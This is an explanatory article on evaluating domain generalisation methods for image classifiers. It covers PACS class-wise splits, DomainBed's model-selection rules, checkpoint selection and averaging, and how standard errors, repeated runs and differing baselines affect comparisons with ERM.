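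In an extreme version of the experiment, Sivaprasad and colleagues trained a network on paintings of all seven classes, and it classified 61.7% of sketches correctly. They then replaced the giraffe paintings with giraffe sketches and retrained. The new network labelled every sketch as a giraffe, and accuracy fell to 13%. Every sketch in the training data was a giraffe, so the network had learned to identify giraffes by style.

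By a standard measure, the distance between the training and test images fell from 147.5 to 96.0, yet accuracy also fell sharply. That measure doesn't capture the relation between style and label, which is what had changed. Ordinary PACS evaluation includes every class in every source style, so it mostly tests whether a network can handle unfamiliar images. Class-wise splits also test whether the network avoids using style to predict the class.

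The choice of evaluation can change which methods look useful. In the implementation by Sivaprasad and colleagues, gradient reversal, the technique DANN uses to remove domain information, scored 86.2% on the class-wise split, well above ERM. In the usual evaluation, it scored 86.4%, below ERM's 89.1%. DANN itself scored only 74.4% on the class-wise split. Implementation details clearly matter a great deal here, so the results do not settle whether removing style information is a good general remedy.

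### How many styles would be enough?

Training on more styles does seem to help. Sivaprasad and colleagues added training styles one at a time while keeping the total number of images fixed, and accuracy on the held-out style rose. Their explanation is that a network fitting several styles tends to use the features those styles share. It is hard to know how many styles would be enough to expect good results on most new ones.

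Wang, Wu and Zhang (2024), in *Lost Domain Generalization Is a Natural Consequence of Lack of Training Domains*, prove a lower bound. Their measure is excess error, the amount by which a learned classifier's average error over domains exceeds that of the best possible classifier. They allow the learner unlimited images from each of E source domains. Even so, for every learning method there is some distribution of domains on which its expected excess error is at least

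c × min( (m − 1)/(E h), √((m − 1)/E) ).

Here m is the number of distinct inputs, c is a constant, and h, between 0 and 1, is the minimum degree to which domains agree about the labels. Each domain is like one vote on the correct label for each input, so more images from the same domain add no new votes. When the domains barely agree, the second term applies, and halving the error takes four times as many domains.

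The proof assumes that domains are independent draws from one distribution, that they all contain the same finite set of inputs, and that there are only two labels. It also requires at least as many source domains as the VC dimension of the family of classifiers, which is the largest number of inputs that the family can label in every possible way. PACS meets none of these conditions. Its styles share no images, and a dog has the same label in every style, whereas labels change between domains in the proof's hard cases. The theorem shows that three sources can be far too few in the worst case, but not that a shortage of styles caused the errors on PACS.

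Wang, Wu and Zhang supported the theorem with experiments on coloured and rotated MNIST. On the coloured digits, ERM's accuracy rose from 67.0% with four source domains to 72.3% with ten and 74.4% with 192, close to the 75% ceiling set by random label errors. But they sampled the strength of the link between colour and label uniformly from its whole range, so with many domains colour became nearly useless for predicting the label in the pooled data, as it was in the test. Each extra domain also added training images. They left out PACS because they could not create a new drawing style by varying a single number.

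Dwork and colleagues give upper and lower bounds using what they call the domain shattering dimension. Given an error threshold τ and a margin α, a family of classifiers shatters a set of domains if, for every split of the set into two groups, some classifier in the family has error below τ − α on every domain in one group and above τ on every domain in the other. The dimension d is the size of the largest set the family can shatter.

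Suppose a learner sees n randomly drawn domains and picks the classifier whose worst error on them is lowest. With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of new domains on which its error exceeds τ is at most of order (d log² n + log(1/δ))/n. A nearly matching lower bound, of order (d + log(1/δ))/n, holds for a slightly larger family of domains and a stricter threshold. The result assumes, as mentioned, that some classifier in the family does acceptably on every domain. It does not cover ordinary ERM, which would pick a classifier with 0% error on half the domains and 50% on the rest over one with 30% error on every domain.

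The result gives no useful guarantee for a large neural network on PACS. Such a network can fit almost any labelling of the images, so it could do well on any chosen group of the four styles and badly on the others. The dimension is therefore at least four, and probably far higher, but the network trains on only three styles.

A guarantee is possible if the domains are similar enough. Dwork and colleagues prove this for collections with a few representative domains, where the relevant classifiers have nearly the same error on each domain as on one of the representatives. The dimension is then at most the number of representatives. A guarantee for a new drawing style therefore depends on whether classifiers behave on it much as they do on a style already in the training data.

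### Why not label some sketches?

Anyone who needs to classify sketches could label a few hundred of them and would probably do much better than a network trained without any. Li and colleagues accept this argument for photos, which are plentiful enough to collect as needed, but argue that some artistic styles have too few examples in existence to train a good model. Sketches are an awkward illustration, since they are the largest domain in PACS, but they can stand in for styles that are scarce.

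Labels can also be hard to get even where images are plentiful. Dwork and colleagues give the example of rural regions with few diagnostic tools, and add that unlabelled data are often easy to collect there, which is a reason to consider domain adaptation as well. Domain generalisation is most clearly useful when the target domain is unknown in advance or when the classifier must work on it before anyone can collect data.

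Labelling some sketches also helps only if the labels cover enough classes. Sivaprasad and colleagues continued the giraffe experiment by replacing the paintings of one more class at a time with sketches. Accuracy on sketches was 13.3% with giraffes alone, 55.7% after adding elephants, 73.9% after dogs, 75.8% after guitars and 96.0% after horses. The network had reached 61.7% without training on any sketches, so it took three classes of sketches to do better. The later figures may be too high if the test included sketches that the network had trained on.

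## DomainBed: choosing a model without data from the test domain

A few hundred labelled sketches would also show which of the trained candidate networks handles sketches best. Domain generalisation rules this out, so researchers have to choose a network using only the source domains. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed to compare algorithms under identical conditions, and they ran every comparison with three ways of choosing the network.

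Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz published the DomainBed study in July 2020 and again at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2021. They reran everything with more algorithms for the conference version, so most of the numbers changed slightly.

### The experiment

The first version of DomainBed covers seven datasets and nine algorithms. The datasets are rotated MNIST, coloured MNIST, PACS, VLCS, Office-Home (everyday objects in four styles), Terra Incognita (wild animals photographed by automatic cameras at four locations) and DomainNet (586,575 images of 345 kinds of object in six styles). The algorithms are ERM, IRM, GroupDRO, CORAL, MMD, DANN, C-DANN (a variant of DANN that matches features within each class), Mixup (which trains on blends of images from different domains) and MLDG (which simulates a shift between domains during training).

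For each algorithm and each held-out domain, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz followed these steps:

1. Split the images of every domain at random into a large part (80%) and a small part (20%).
2. Draw 20 sets of hyperparameters at random, and train a network with each on the large parts of the source domains.
3. Choose one candidate by each selection rule, using the small parts.
4. Score the chosen network on the large part of the held-out domain.

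"In Search of Lost Domain Generalization" repeats the whole study three times, with new hyperparameters, starting weights and data splits each time, and reports the means. The differences between repetitions therefore include variation due to chance in the hyperparameter search, which many earlier papers ignored.

The study required training 45,900 networks. The seven datasets have 31 domains to hold out, so the steps above account for 31 × 9 × 20 × 3 = 16,740 of them. The other 29,160, nearly two thirds of the total, must have gone mostly into leave-one-domain-out selection, which needs the most training of the three rules because it requires extra networks trained without a second domain.

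### What each rule takes for granted

Source validation assumes that the target resembles the sources, and leave-one-domain-out selection assumes that all the domains come from one population. Source data cannot confirm either assumption. Oracle selection makes neither assumption but requires labelled target data, which users of domain generalisation lack by definition.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz included the oracle because an algorithm without a good selection rule may still be a useful step towards a better one. They restricted it because a researcher with unlimited access to labelled target data could train on them, which would make the results meaningless. They capped the oracle at 20 queries per algorithm, trained every network for the same fixed number of steps and applied the oracle only to the last checkpoint. Early stopping would have multiplied the number of queries, because a researcher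 could have tested every saved checkpoint of every run.

An oracle score can be too high, because target labels guided the choice, or too low, because oracle selection covered fewer candidates. In the conference version, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also tried limiting the number of target images instead of the number of queries, but the results varied too much between runs.

The conference version also includes a larger search on PACS, which shows why the number of queries matters. With 100 hyperparameter settings instead of 20, ERM's oracle score rose from 86.7% to 88.0%, while its score with source validation went from 85.5% to 85.2%. Leave-one-domain-out selection improved from 83.0% to 84.4% but still came last. The larger search helped only the two rules that test a network on a style it wasn't trained on.

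### Scores under the three rules

These are the mean accuracies from the first version, in per cent. The last two rows average all seven datasets.

| Dataset | Algorithm | Source validation | Leave-one-domain-out selection | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | ERM | 85.7 | 83.3 | 87.1 |
| PACS | IRM | 84.4 | 82.9 | 84.6 |
| Rotated MNIST | ERM | 98.0 | 98.0 | 98.1 |
| Rotated MNIST | IRM | 97.9 | 97.7 | 97.9 |
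| Coloured MNIST | ERM | 52.0 | 34.2 | 58.5 |
| Coloured MNIST | IRM | 51.8 | 36.3 | 70.2 |
| All seven | ERM | 67.0 | 63.8 | 68.9 |
| All seven | IRM | 66.0 | 62.9 | 69.2 |

On PACS, ERM's accuracy varies by 3.8 points depending on the model-selection rule. Under source validation, the nine algorithms span 3.2 points, from 82.8% for C-DANN to 86.0% for CORAL. A paper that compared its own method under the oracle with ERM under source validation could thus report a gain of more than a point even if its method were no better than ERM.

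ERM did worse on PACS with leave-one-domain-out selection, even though this method imitates the final test. One plausible reason is that the method scores each setting using networks trained on two styles instead of three, and the best settings for two styles may not be the best for three. Each score also depends on only three held-out styles, which differ a lot in difficulty.

ERM's average accuracy over the seven datasets is 3.2 points lower with leave-one-domain-out selection than with source validation, and coloured MNIST accounts for about 2.5 of those points.

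### Why coloured MNIST reverses the verdict on IRM

Arjovsky and colleagues designed Coloured MNIST for their paper on IRM. It has the same task and the same share of wrong labels as Rotated-Colored MNIST, so a network that reads every digit correctly and ignores colour scores about 75% in every domain. Each digit has one of two colours, and the colour agrees with the label for 90% of the images in the first domain, 80% in the second and 10% in the third. In the conference version of their paper, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call these domains +90%, +80% and −90%.

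The first version gives these accuracies for each target domain:

| Target | ERM, source validation | ERM, leave-one-domain-out | ERM, oracle | IRM, source validation | IRM, leave-one-domain-out | IRM, oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +90% | 72.7 | 46.0 | 72.3 | 72.0 | 49.3 | 72.7 |
| +80% | 73.2 | 46.6 | 73.1 | 73.2 | 49.5 | 72.8 |
| −90% | 10.0 | 10.0 | 30.0 | 10.1 | 10.0 | 65.2 |

When the target is +90%, the sources are +80% and −90%. Colour agrees with the label in about 45% of the pooled source images, so it is almost useless for prediction and ERM learns to use digit shape instead. The same happens when the target is +80%. The colour shortcut matters only when the target is −90%, because colour then agrees with the label in 85% of the pooled source images. A network that uses only colour gets 85% accuracy on the sources, compared with 75% for one that uses only digit shape,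 but it gets only 10% on the target.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz drew IRM's penalty weight at random between 0.1 and 100,000. With a weak penalty, IRM behaves much like ERM and relies on colour. With a strong enough penalty, it can learn to rely on the digit. Such a network scores about ten points lower on held-back source data, so source validation, which picks the model with the highest source accuracy, discards it. Oracle selection uses accuracy on the target domain and keeps it, which is why IRM's score on −90% rises from 10.1% to 65.2%.

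IRM and ERM therefore tie on coloured MNIST under source validation, while IRM leads by 11.7 points under the oracle. That lead reflects a real effect of IRM's penalty on what the networks learned, because both algorithms had 20 settings and the best ERM setting reached only 30.0% on the −90% domain. But someone who had only the two source domains and chose by accuracy would never have picked the good IRM network.

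Leave-one-domain-out selection can favour settings that barely learn. Suppose that the target is +90%. The rule trains on +80% and tests on −90%, then does the reverse. A network that follows colour is right on 10% of the test images in the first case and 20% in the second, an average of 15%, while a network that has learned nothing scores 50%. This probably explains the scores near 50% in the table. In the conference version, ERM scored 50.0% and 50.1% on these two targets. IRM could not help, because it works by comparing training domains and had only one.

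When the target is −90%, both sources reward the same use of colour, so leave-one-domain-out selection approves of the shortcut as well.

A different rule based on source data could in principle find the network that reads the digits. Following colour gives 90% on one source and 80% on the other, while reading the digits gives about 75% on both, so a rule that favoured equal accuracy across the sources would prefer reading. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz mention a similar published proposal, which selects models by the training loss, often including the algorithm's own penalty. Any such rule assumes that the shortcut will weaken or reverse in the target domain. If the target had resembled the sources, choosing the network that reads the digits would have lowered accuracy by about ten points.

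### Why the rule hardly matters on rotated MNIST

All three rules give ERM between 98.0% and 98.1% on rotated MNIST. The angle carries no information about the label, so networks have no shortcut that would raise accuracy on the source domains and lower it on the target. Most reasonable settings also reach about the maximum accuracy, so the rules are choosing between networks of nearly equal quality.

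The exceptions come from unstable training. In the first version, DANN scored 97.9% with source validation and 89.1% with leave-one-domain-out selection, mostly because its mean accuracy at 15° fell to 78.1%, with a huge spread between the three repetitions. In the conference version, VREx, a relative of IRM that penalises differences in loss between the source domains, fell to 74.0% at 60° in the same way. A setting that worked for the smaller sets of source angles apparently failed when Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used it to train the final network.

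### One extra point on PACS

Mahajan and colleagues' comparison on PACS shows how much the model-selection rule can affect a ranking of published methods. They used ResNet-18, a smaller network than DomainBed's ResNet-50, and listed some methods under both source-domain and target-domain validation. RandMatch pairs random images of the same class. MDGHybrid extends MatchDG with pairs made by altering an image, so that the correct match is known. G2DM is an earlier method related to DANN.

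| Method | Source validation (%) | Target validation (%) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| G2DM | 81.2 | 83.3 | 2.2 |
| RandMatch | 81.9 | 82.9 | 1.0 |
| MatchDG | 83.2 | 84.6 | 1.4 |
| MDGHybrid | 84.4 | 85.5 | 1.2 |

Mahajan and colleagues compared these with ERM and seven published methods, whose averages run from 80.4% to 85.2%. When the eight scores are ranked, five of the seven gaps between adjacent scores are smaller than one percentage point, so the gain from validating on the target domain is often large enough to move a method above a competitor.

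The choice of validation data also changes the top of the ranking. With source validation, MDGHybrid is behind two methods, DDEC (84.5%) and RSC (85.2%), but it is ahead of both with target validation. The selection rules for DDEC and RSC are undisclosed, so readers can't tell from the published scores which comparison is fair. DDEC was trained on PACS and also on images from outside it, which is another reason for caution.

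### Choosing between checkpoints that look equally good

DomainBed's rules choose hyperparameters and checkpoints together. *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies only checkpoint selection. It first proves that no rule using only source data is guaranteed to pick the most accurate checkpoint for every possible target domain.

Suppose that checkpoints a and b give different answers for some image x, and consider two possible target domains that contain only x. The correct label is a's answer in the first domain and b's answer in the second, so a is always right in the first and always wrong in the second, and the reverse holds for b. The source data are the same in both cases, so a rule that uses only source data picks the same checkpoint in both, or picks at random with the same probabilities. No checkpoint is best in both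 domains, so the rule cannot be certain of picking the best one in both.

This proof applies the argument about hospitals with opposite labels to choosing a model. Single-image domains are unrealistic targets, and the proof doesn't rule out selection rules that work well on realistic ones. But it does show that any guarantee requires an assumption about the target domain.

Liu and colleagues also describe an assumption under which higher source accuracy implies higher target accuracy. A checkpoint's target accuracy can be written as ψ(source accuracy) + ε, where ψ is an increasing function and ε is specific to that checkpoint. If the gap in ψ between two checkpoints exceeds the largest difference in ε between any two checkpoints, the one with higher source accuracy also has higher target accuracy. Nobody can check this in advance, because ε depends on the target. The condition is easier to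 meet when the two checkpoints differ more in source accuracy.

Their experiments are consistent with this. They trained ERM, CORAL, GroupDRO, IRM and VREx on PACS, Office-Home and Terra Incognita, with four held-out domains per dataset, three hyperparameter settings and three seeds, for a total of 540 runs. They saved a checkpoint every 100 steps, 51 per run.

Among checkpoints whose source accuracy was within half a point of the best, source accuracy barely predicted target accuracy. The average rank correlation between the two (1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones) was −0.05 on Office-Home, 0.14 on PACS and 0.07 on Terra Incognita. On PACS, the checkpoint with the best source accuracy averaged 80.7% on the target, compared with 80.4% for a random pick from the near-best group.

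Source accuracy is still essential for ruling out bad checkpoints. When Liu and colleagues ignored it on Office-Home and chose the checkpoint with the best-calibrated probabilities, they selected the untrained network in 94.4% of runs, and target accuracy averaged 2.6%. The untrained network gives each of the 65 classes about the same probability, so it is well calibrated even though it can't tell them apart.

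Their own rule therefore keeps the checkpoints within half a point of the best source accuracy, then picks the one with the most reliable probabilities on held-back source data. They measure reliability with two errors, the negative log-likelihood and the class-wise calibration error. The first is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability, and the second is the mismatch between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies for each class. They rescale both errors within the remaining checkpoints and choose the checkpoint whose larger error is smallest.

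In 264 of the 540 runs, the rule picked a different checkpoint from ordinary source validation, one that looked equally good on the sources. Target accuracy fell in 118 of those runs, by a point or more in 76, so the switch was nearly as likely to lower accuracy as not. Over the 360 runs on Office-Home and Terra Incognita, which were not used to develop the rule's main settings, mean target accuracy rose by 0.21 points, with a 95% interval from −0.06 to 0.50. On PACS it fell by 0.17 points.

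The predicted probabilities did improve on average, which would matter to someone who uses them to decide when to consult a person. Liu and colleagues also got better probabilities when they used leave-one-domain-out selection to choose checkpoints for ERM and VREx. For ERM on Office-Home, the calibration error fell from 11.7% to 9.3%, while accuracy stayed at 65.8%. They had to train 216 extra networks to cover two algorithms and two datasets.

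### Averaging checkpoints instead of picking one

When many checkpoints look equally good, one option is to combine them instead of choosing one. SWAD (Cha et al., 2021) averages a network's weights over a stretch of training, from roughly when the loss on held-back source data stops falling until that loss has clearly risen again. The result is a single network, so it takes no more compute to run than any one checkpoint. Ensemble of Averages (Arpit et al., 2022) keeps a moving average of the weights within each of several independent runs and combines the predictions of the averaged networks.

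Liu and colleagues tested a rough version of SWAD on Office-Home, averaging the weights of checkpoints saved every 100 steps instead of the weights at every step. In 180 new runs, mean target accuracy was 62.6%, compared with 60.9% for source validation and 61.0% for their own rule. Calibration errors were also lower. These scores are below DomainBed's on the same dataset partly because Liu and colleagues averaged over all their hyperparameter settings instead of picking the best.

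The gain depended on recomputing the stored averages that batch normalisation uses to rescale signals inside the network. The values stored during training no longer fit once the weights have been averaged. When Liu and colleagues kept the stored values from the first checkpoint in the stretch, accuracy was only 48.4%. Recomputing them on 500 batches of source images raised it to 62.6%. The experiment therefore supports averaging and recomputing together, but doesn't show how much averaging contributes by itself.

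Averaging helps with the noise between neighbouring checkpoints, but it still requires choosing hyperparameters and still relies on source data. On coloured MNIST with the −90% domain as the target, averaging networks that all predict from colour would most likely produce another network that does the same.

### How far the result on ERM reaches

DomainBed is best known for finding that no algorithm beat ERM by more than a point on average. In the first version, under source validation, ERM averaged 67.0% over the seven datasets and the best algorithm, CORAL, averaged 67.2%. MMD had the largest lead over ERM under both leave-one-domain-out selection (0.9 points) and oracle selection (0.5 points).

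Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz repeated the claim in the conference version, which has fourteen algorithms and 58,000 networks, but one result in that version contradicts it. Under leave-one-domain-out selection, CORAL averaged 65.0%, 1.8 points above ERM's 63.2%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also report that no improvement over ERM was statistically significant, but this is weaker evidence with only three repetitions.

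Under source validation in the conference version, CORAL's average lead over ERM was 0.9 points. It equalled ERM on the two MNIST datasets and beat it on the other five by 0.6 to 2.2 points. Neither MNIST dataset could have shown much difference, because source validation cannot favour a method for avoiding the colour shortcut, and accuracy on rotated MNIST is at its ceiling. Without these two datasets, CORAL's lead averages about 1.3 points. That is still small, but whether CORAL beats ERM by "more than one point" depends on which datasets are included.

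The same averaging can make a method look better than it is. In the first version, IRM's average with oracle selection is 0.3 points above ERM's, entirely because of coloured MNIST. On the other six datasets, IRM averages 1.8 points less than ERM.

Many of the ties may occur because source validation chooses settings under which the algorithms behave like ERM. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that most of the algorithms have such settings, for example a penalty close to zero. A tie of this kind shows little about what the algorithm can do at its best, as happened with IRM on coloured MNIST. Oracle selection is a partial check, because it would find a good setting that source validation had missed. On PACS in the first version, the best oracle score was 87.2%, for GroupDRO, against 87.1% for ERM. Apart from coloured MNIST, the largest lead over ERM under the oracle was 2.4 points, for C-DANN on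 VLCS. So for most of these datasets, poor selection was not hiding a much better algorithm among the settings tried.

DomainBed's comparison used only 20 random combinations of hyperparameters per algorithm, but some algorithms have more to tune than others. ERM has a learning rate, a batch size and two hyperparameters that limit overfitting. DANN adds several more for its second classifier, so 20 random draws cover its possible combinations less thoroughly. The larger search, with 100 combinations, covered only ERM on PACS, so it cannot show whether DANN would have gained more.

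In the first version of the paper, ERM beat the best published result on all four datasets compared. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz credit the larger network, data augmentation, careful tuning and, on rotated MNIST, the use of all the digits. By the conference version, RSC, a method that suppresses a network's most active features during training, had reached 87.8% on PACS, above ERM's 85.5%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz then claimed only that ERM was ahead on average across the four datasets, with 81.9% against 81.6% for the best published competitor on each.

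When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ran RSC in DomainBed, it scored 85.2% on PACS, 2.6 points below its published result and slightly below ERM. The difference could come from the selection rule, the hyperparameters or some other detail of the original set-up that legitimately improved the method. They acknowledge that they can claim an algorithm does not beat ERM only for a particular experimental setting, and they leave readers to judge whether theirs is the relevant one. In 2021 they recommended ERM, as a safe choice, or CORAL, which had the highest average.

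## Repeated runs: how much of a difference in scores is chance

In DomainBed's first version, CORAL led ERM on PACS by 0.3 points. Anyone who trained both again would get slightly different scores, and ERM might come out ahead. At least five things could change from one attempt to the next:

- The starting weights and the order of the training images. A PACS network usually starts from ImageNet weights, so only its new final layer is random at first, but random image order and random augmentation still lead each run to a different final network.
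- The hyperparameter search. One method's 20 random draws may include a very good setting while another's do not.
- The split of each source domain into images for training and images for choosing the model.
- The checkpoint. Target accuracy can differ a lot between checkpoints that look equally good on the sources.
- The test images. A few thousand other sketches would give a slightly different accuracy even for the same network.

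### What "three seeds" covers

Most papers report a mean over three seeds, followed by a ±. Researchers usually fix the hyperparameters first and then change only the seed. The ± then reflects variation from the starting weights and the image order, and also from the choice of checkpoint if they choose one separately for each run. It reflects variation from the data split only if the seed also sets the split, as in *A Controlled Evaluation of Curvature-Inspired Scalar Feature Scaling for Domain Generalization* (Gupta and Sethi, 2026).

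The spread across runs of the winning hyperparameter setting leaves out the luck of the search that found it. Three runs of that setting may agree closely even when a second search would have found a different winner with a different score. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that one algorithm could beat another only because of a lucky random search, so they included the search in each of their three repetitions of the DomainBed study.

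Repeated runs capture only part of the variation due to the choice of test images. Each run scores the network on a random 80% of the held-out domain, so any two runs share about four fifths of their test images. If the PACS images are a sample of a larger set in the same styles, this choice gives ERM's accuracy a standard error of about 0.4 points on photos, 0.7 on sketches, 0.8 on paintings and 1.0 on cartoons, or about 0.4 for the mean of the four. Much of this error cancels when two methods are tested on the same images, because images that are difficult for one tend to be difficult for the other. The standard error is larger for small test sets and can reach 2.5 points with 400 images, as in one of the X-ray experiments described later.

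### CORAL against ERM on PACS

With source validation, CORAL scored 86.0% on PACS with a standard error of 0.2, and ERM scored 85.7% with a standard error of 0.5. The standard error of the difference between two independent means is the square root of the sum of the squared standard errors:

√(0.2² + 0.5²) = √0.29 ≈ 0.54.

The 0.3-point difference is little more than half its standard error. If the two methods were equally accurate, a difference at least this large would appear more than half the time. With only three repetitions each, the 95% interval for CORAL's true lead runs from about −1.6 to +2.2 points.

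CORAL also had the highest score of nine algorithms, and the highest of several scores tends to be partly luck. If all nine had the same true accuracy and each score had a standard error of 0.5 points, the highest score would be about 0.7 points above the true accuracy on average. CORAL's lead is less than half of that.

### Repetitions needed to detect half a point

Suppose that a new method really is half a point better than ERM on PACS. A standard formula gives the number of complete repetitions per method needed to have an 80% chance of finding a difference that is significant at the 5% level:

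n = 2σ² (1.96 + 0.84)² / δ².

Here δ is the true difference, σ is the standard deviation between repetitions, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution values for the 5% level and the 80% chance, respectively. ERM's standard error of 0.5 over three repetitions gives σ = 0.5 × √3 ≈ 0.87. If the new method varies as much as ERM does, n = 2 × 0.75 × 7.84 / 0.25 = 47.04, which rounds up to 48.

One repetition on PACS requires training 80 networks (20 settings for each of four held-out styles), so comparing two methods this way would take 7,680 networks, about a sixth of the number trained for the first version of DomainBed. With three repetitions per method, the true difference would have to be about 2.7 points for the same 80% chance of detecting it. The gap between the best and worst of the nine algorithms on PACS was 3.2 points.

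The figure of 48 is rough, because three repetitions give a poor estimate of σ and the number needed grows with σ². Fewer than ten repetitions would be enough if both methods varied as little as CORAL did, but it would take about 230 if both varied as much as IRM, whose standard error was 1.1. Researchers can lower these numbers by giving both methods the same splits and seeds and analysing the differences in score, as long as the two scores tend to rise and fall together.

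### What the ± stands for

The ± in DomainBed is a standard error, which describes the uncertainty of the mean. In *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (Behnam and Wang, 2026), ± is the standard deviation over five seeds, which describes the spread of single runs. The standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs, so for the same five runs the standard deviation is more than twice as large.

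Confusing standard deviations with standard errors can change a conclusion. On coloured MNIST with the reversed colour, Behnam and Wang's method scored 45.2 ± 10.0 and ERM scored 27.2 ± 11.3. The ± values are standard deviations, so the 18-point lead has a standard error of about 6.7, which makes it 2.7 standard errors. A reader who took the ± values for standard errors would put the lead at only 1.2 standard errors and dismiss it.

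Nguyen and colleagues report PACS results from 2026 as a mean ± over three seeds. Their method scored 90.9 ± 0.7, and the same network trained only to classify, without their alignment penalty, scored 89.1 ± 0.3. If the ± is a standard deviation, the gap of 1.8 points is about four standard errors and is significant at the 5% level (p ≈ 0.03). If it is a standard error, the gap is 2.4 standard errors and is not significant (p ≈ 0.11). Their main table may mix the two, because its ERM scores on Terra Incognita, including the ± values, match DomainBed's at all four camera locations, and DomainBed's ± values are standard errors.

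### Spread depends on the held-out style

Chance variation is much larger for some PACS styles than for others. With source validation, the standard error averaged over DomainBed's nine algorithms was 0.3 points on photos, 0.7 on paintings, 1.1 on cartoons and 1.8 on sketches. C-DANN's standard error on sketches was 3.9 points.

Scores on photos have little room to vary, because every algorithm gets about 97% of them right. Scores on sketches vary more, probably because training on photos, paintings and cartoons does little to determine how a network treats bare outlines, so runs that agree on those three styles can still give different results on sketches.

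The tables by Nguyen and colleagues show the same pattern. SAGM, a method that looks for solutions where small changes to the weights barely affect the loss, scored 96.4 ± 0.6 on photos and 81.0 ± 3.2 on sketches. ERM scored 77.1 ± 0.9 on sketches, 3.9 points lower. That gap is about two standard errors if the ± values are standard deviations, and about 1.2 if they are standard errors. With three seeds, neither result is good evidence that SAGM is better on sketches.

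Some differences on single styles are probably too large to be due to chance. In DomainBed with source validation, GroupDRO scored 72.1 ± 0.7% on sketches and ERM scored 79.1 ± 0.9%, a gap of seven points, or about six standard errors. Under oracle selection, however, GroupDRO scored 80.6% and ERM 80.4%. GroupDRO could evidently do as well as ERM on sketches, but not with the settings chosen by source validation. An effect like this would recur in every repetition of the study.

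### One baseline, four scores

Chance explains only a small part of the differences between papers. The table lists four published PACS scores, each averaged over the four held-out styles, for plain ERM, which is supposed to be the fixed baseline.

| ERM on PACS (%) | Source | Network | Selection and repetitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85.7 | Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz | ResNet-50, fine-tuned | Source validation over 20 random settings, three complete repetitions |
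| 83.8 | Nguyen and colleagues | ResNet-50, fine-tuned | Source validation, three seeds |
| 81.7 | The MatchDG experiments | ResNet-18, fine-tuned | Source validation, three runs |
| 62.2 | Behnam and Wang | ResNet-18, frozen, with a small trained network on top | Five seeds |

The lowest score comes mainly from freezing the pretrained network. Behnam and Wang kept the pretrained ResNet-18 fixed and trained only a small network on its features, so that differences between methods would come from the training objective. Their ERM scored 93.2% on photos, 66.0% on paintings, 51.8% on cartoons and 37.6% on sketches. In the MatchDG experiments, which fine-tuned the whole ResNet-18, ERM scored 95.4% on photos and 74.8% on sketches. Freezing seems to lower accuracy by about two points on photos, which resemble the ImageNet pretraining images, and by 37 points on sketches.

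The gap between 81.7% and 85.7% is probably due mostly to network size. It comes mostly from paintings, where ResNet-18 scored 77.7% and ResNet-50 scored 88.1%. On cartoons, ResNet-18 did about a point better.

The scores of 85.7% and 83.8% are harder to explain, because both come from a fine-tuned ResNet-50 with source validation. The 1.9-point gap is between two and three standard errors, depending on what Nguyen and colleagues' ± means, so chance may account for part of it. Details of the training recipe, such as the optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights), could easily account for the rest. *One-Step Generalization Ratio Guided Optimization for Domain Generalization* (Cho, Kim and Kim, 2025) reports that ERM with a ResNet-50 scored 84.2% on PACS with Adam, 83.6% with AdamW and 79.9% with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD).

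Training length also affects accuracy. With Adam, Cho and colleagues got 84.2% after 5,000 steps, 86.1% after 10,000 and 84.5% after 15,000. With SGD they got 69.8% after 5,000 steps, but their comparison of optimisers lists 79.9% for SGD, a figure taken from an earlier paper with the same protocol. This ten-point difference is larger than the gap between ERM and almost any specialised method on PACS. The two SGD runs used the same dataset, network architecture and number of steps, so the difference probably comes from tuning.

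A new method's score therefore means little when compared with an ERM score from another paper. Nguyen and colleagues' 90.9% is 7.1 points above their ERM score for ResNet-50, but their method uses DeiT-S, a small pretrained transformer. ERM with DeiT-S scored 86.2%. Adding their extra modules, but training only to classify, raised this to 89.1%. So 5.3 of the 7.1 points come from DeiT-S and the extra modules, and 1.8 come from the alignment that the paper proposes.

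Behnam and Wang ran ERM themselves on the same frozen features, which is the right comparison, and their method scored 2.1 points higher on PACS. But they chose their method's penalty weight from four values based on accuracy on the target domain. ERM has no such penalty, so this choice could help only their method.

### A controlled evaluation from October 2026

Gupta and Sethi designed their study to avoid most of these problems. They tested a method that learns a number c for each source domain and divides a network's features by √c during training. The idea came from work on curved geometries, where c is a curvature, but the method uses ordinary features and an ordinary linear classifier.

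The experiment covered six versions, including plain ERM, on PACS, VLCS, Office-Home and Terra Incognita. Each dataset has four domains to hold out, and each combination was run with four seeds, which makes 6 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 384 runs. Every version used the same ResNet-50 weights, data splits and number of training steps, so two versions can be compared on the same held-out domain with the same seed. There was no hyperparameter search, so the results hold for one training recipe.

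They chose checkpoints by source validation and looked at target accuracy only afterwards, although the software recorded it throughout training. They chose the main outcome measure, and set one percentage point as the smallest difference worth caring about, only while revising the paper, when they already knew its first results.

The full method scored below ERM on all four datasets, by 1.01 points on PACS, 0.77 on VLCS, 1.69 on Office-Home and 2.96 on Terra Incognita. The average deficit was 1.61 points, with a conventional 95% interval of 0.04 to 3.17 points, which just excludes zero. Gupta and Sethi still do not claim that the method is worse, because they had chosen a stricter test as their main one.

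The stricter test assumes that the method makes no difference, so each dataset's gap is as likely to be positive as negative. Four datasets then have 2⁴ = 16 equally likely patterns of signs. Four losses and four wins are the two most extreme patterns, so the p-value is 2/16 = 0.125, or 0.25 after a correction for testing two hypotheses. No result on four datasets could have given a lower p-value, however large the deficits. The test would need at least six datasets to get below 0.05, even without the correction.

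The test counts datasets rather than runs because treating the 16 combinations of seed and held-out domain in each dataset as independent would make the evidence look much stronger than it is. Four seeds on the same held-out domain show how much training varies, but they don't measure accuracy on other domains.

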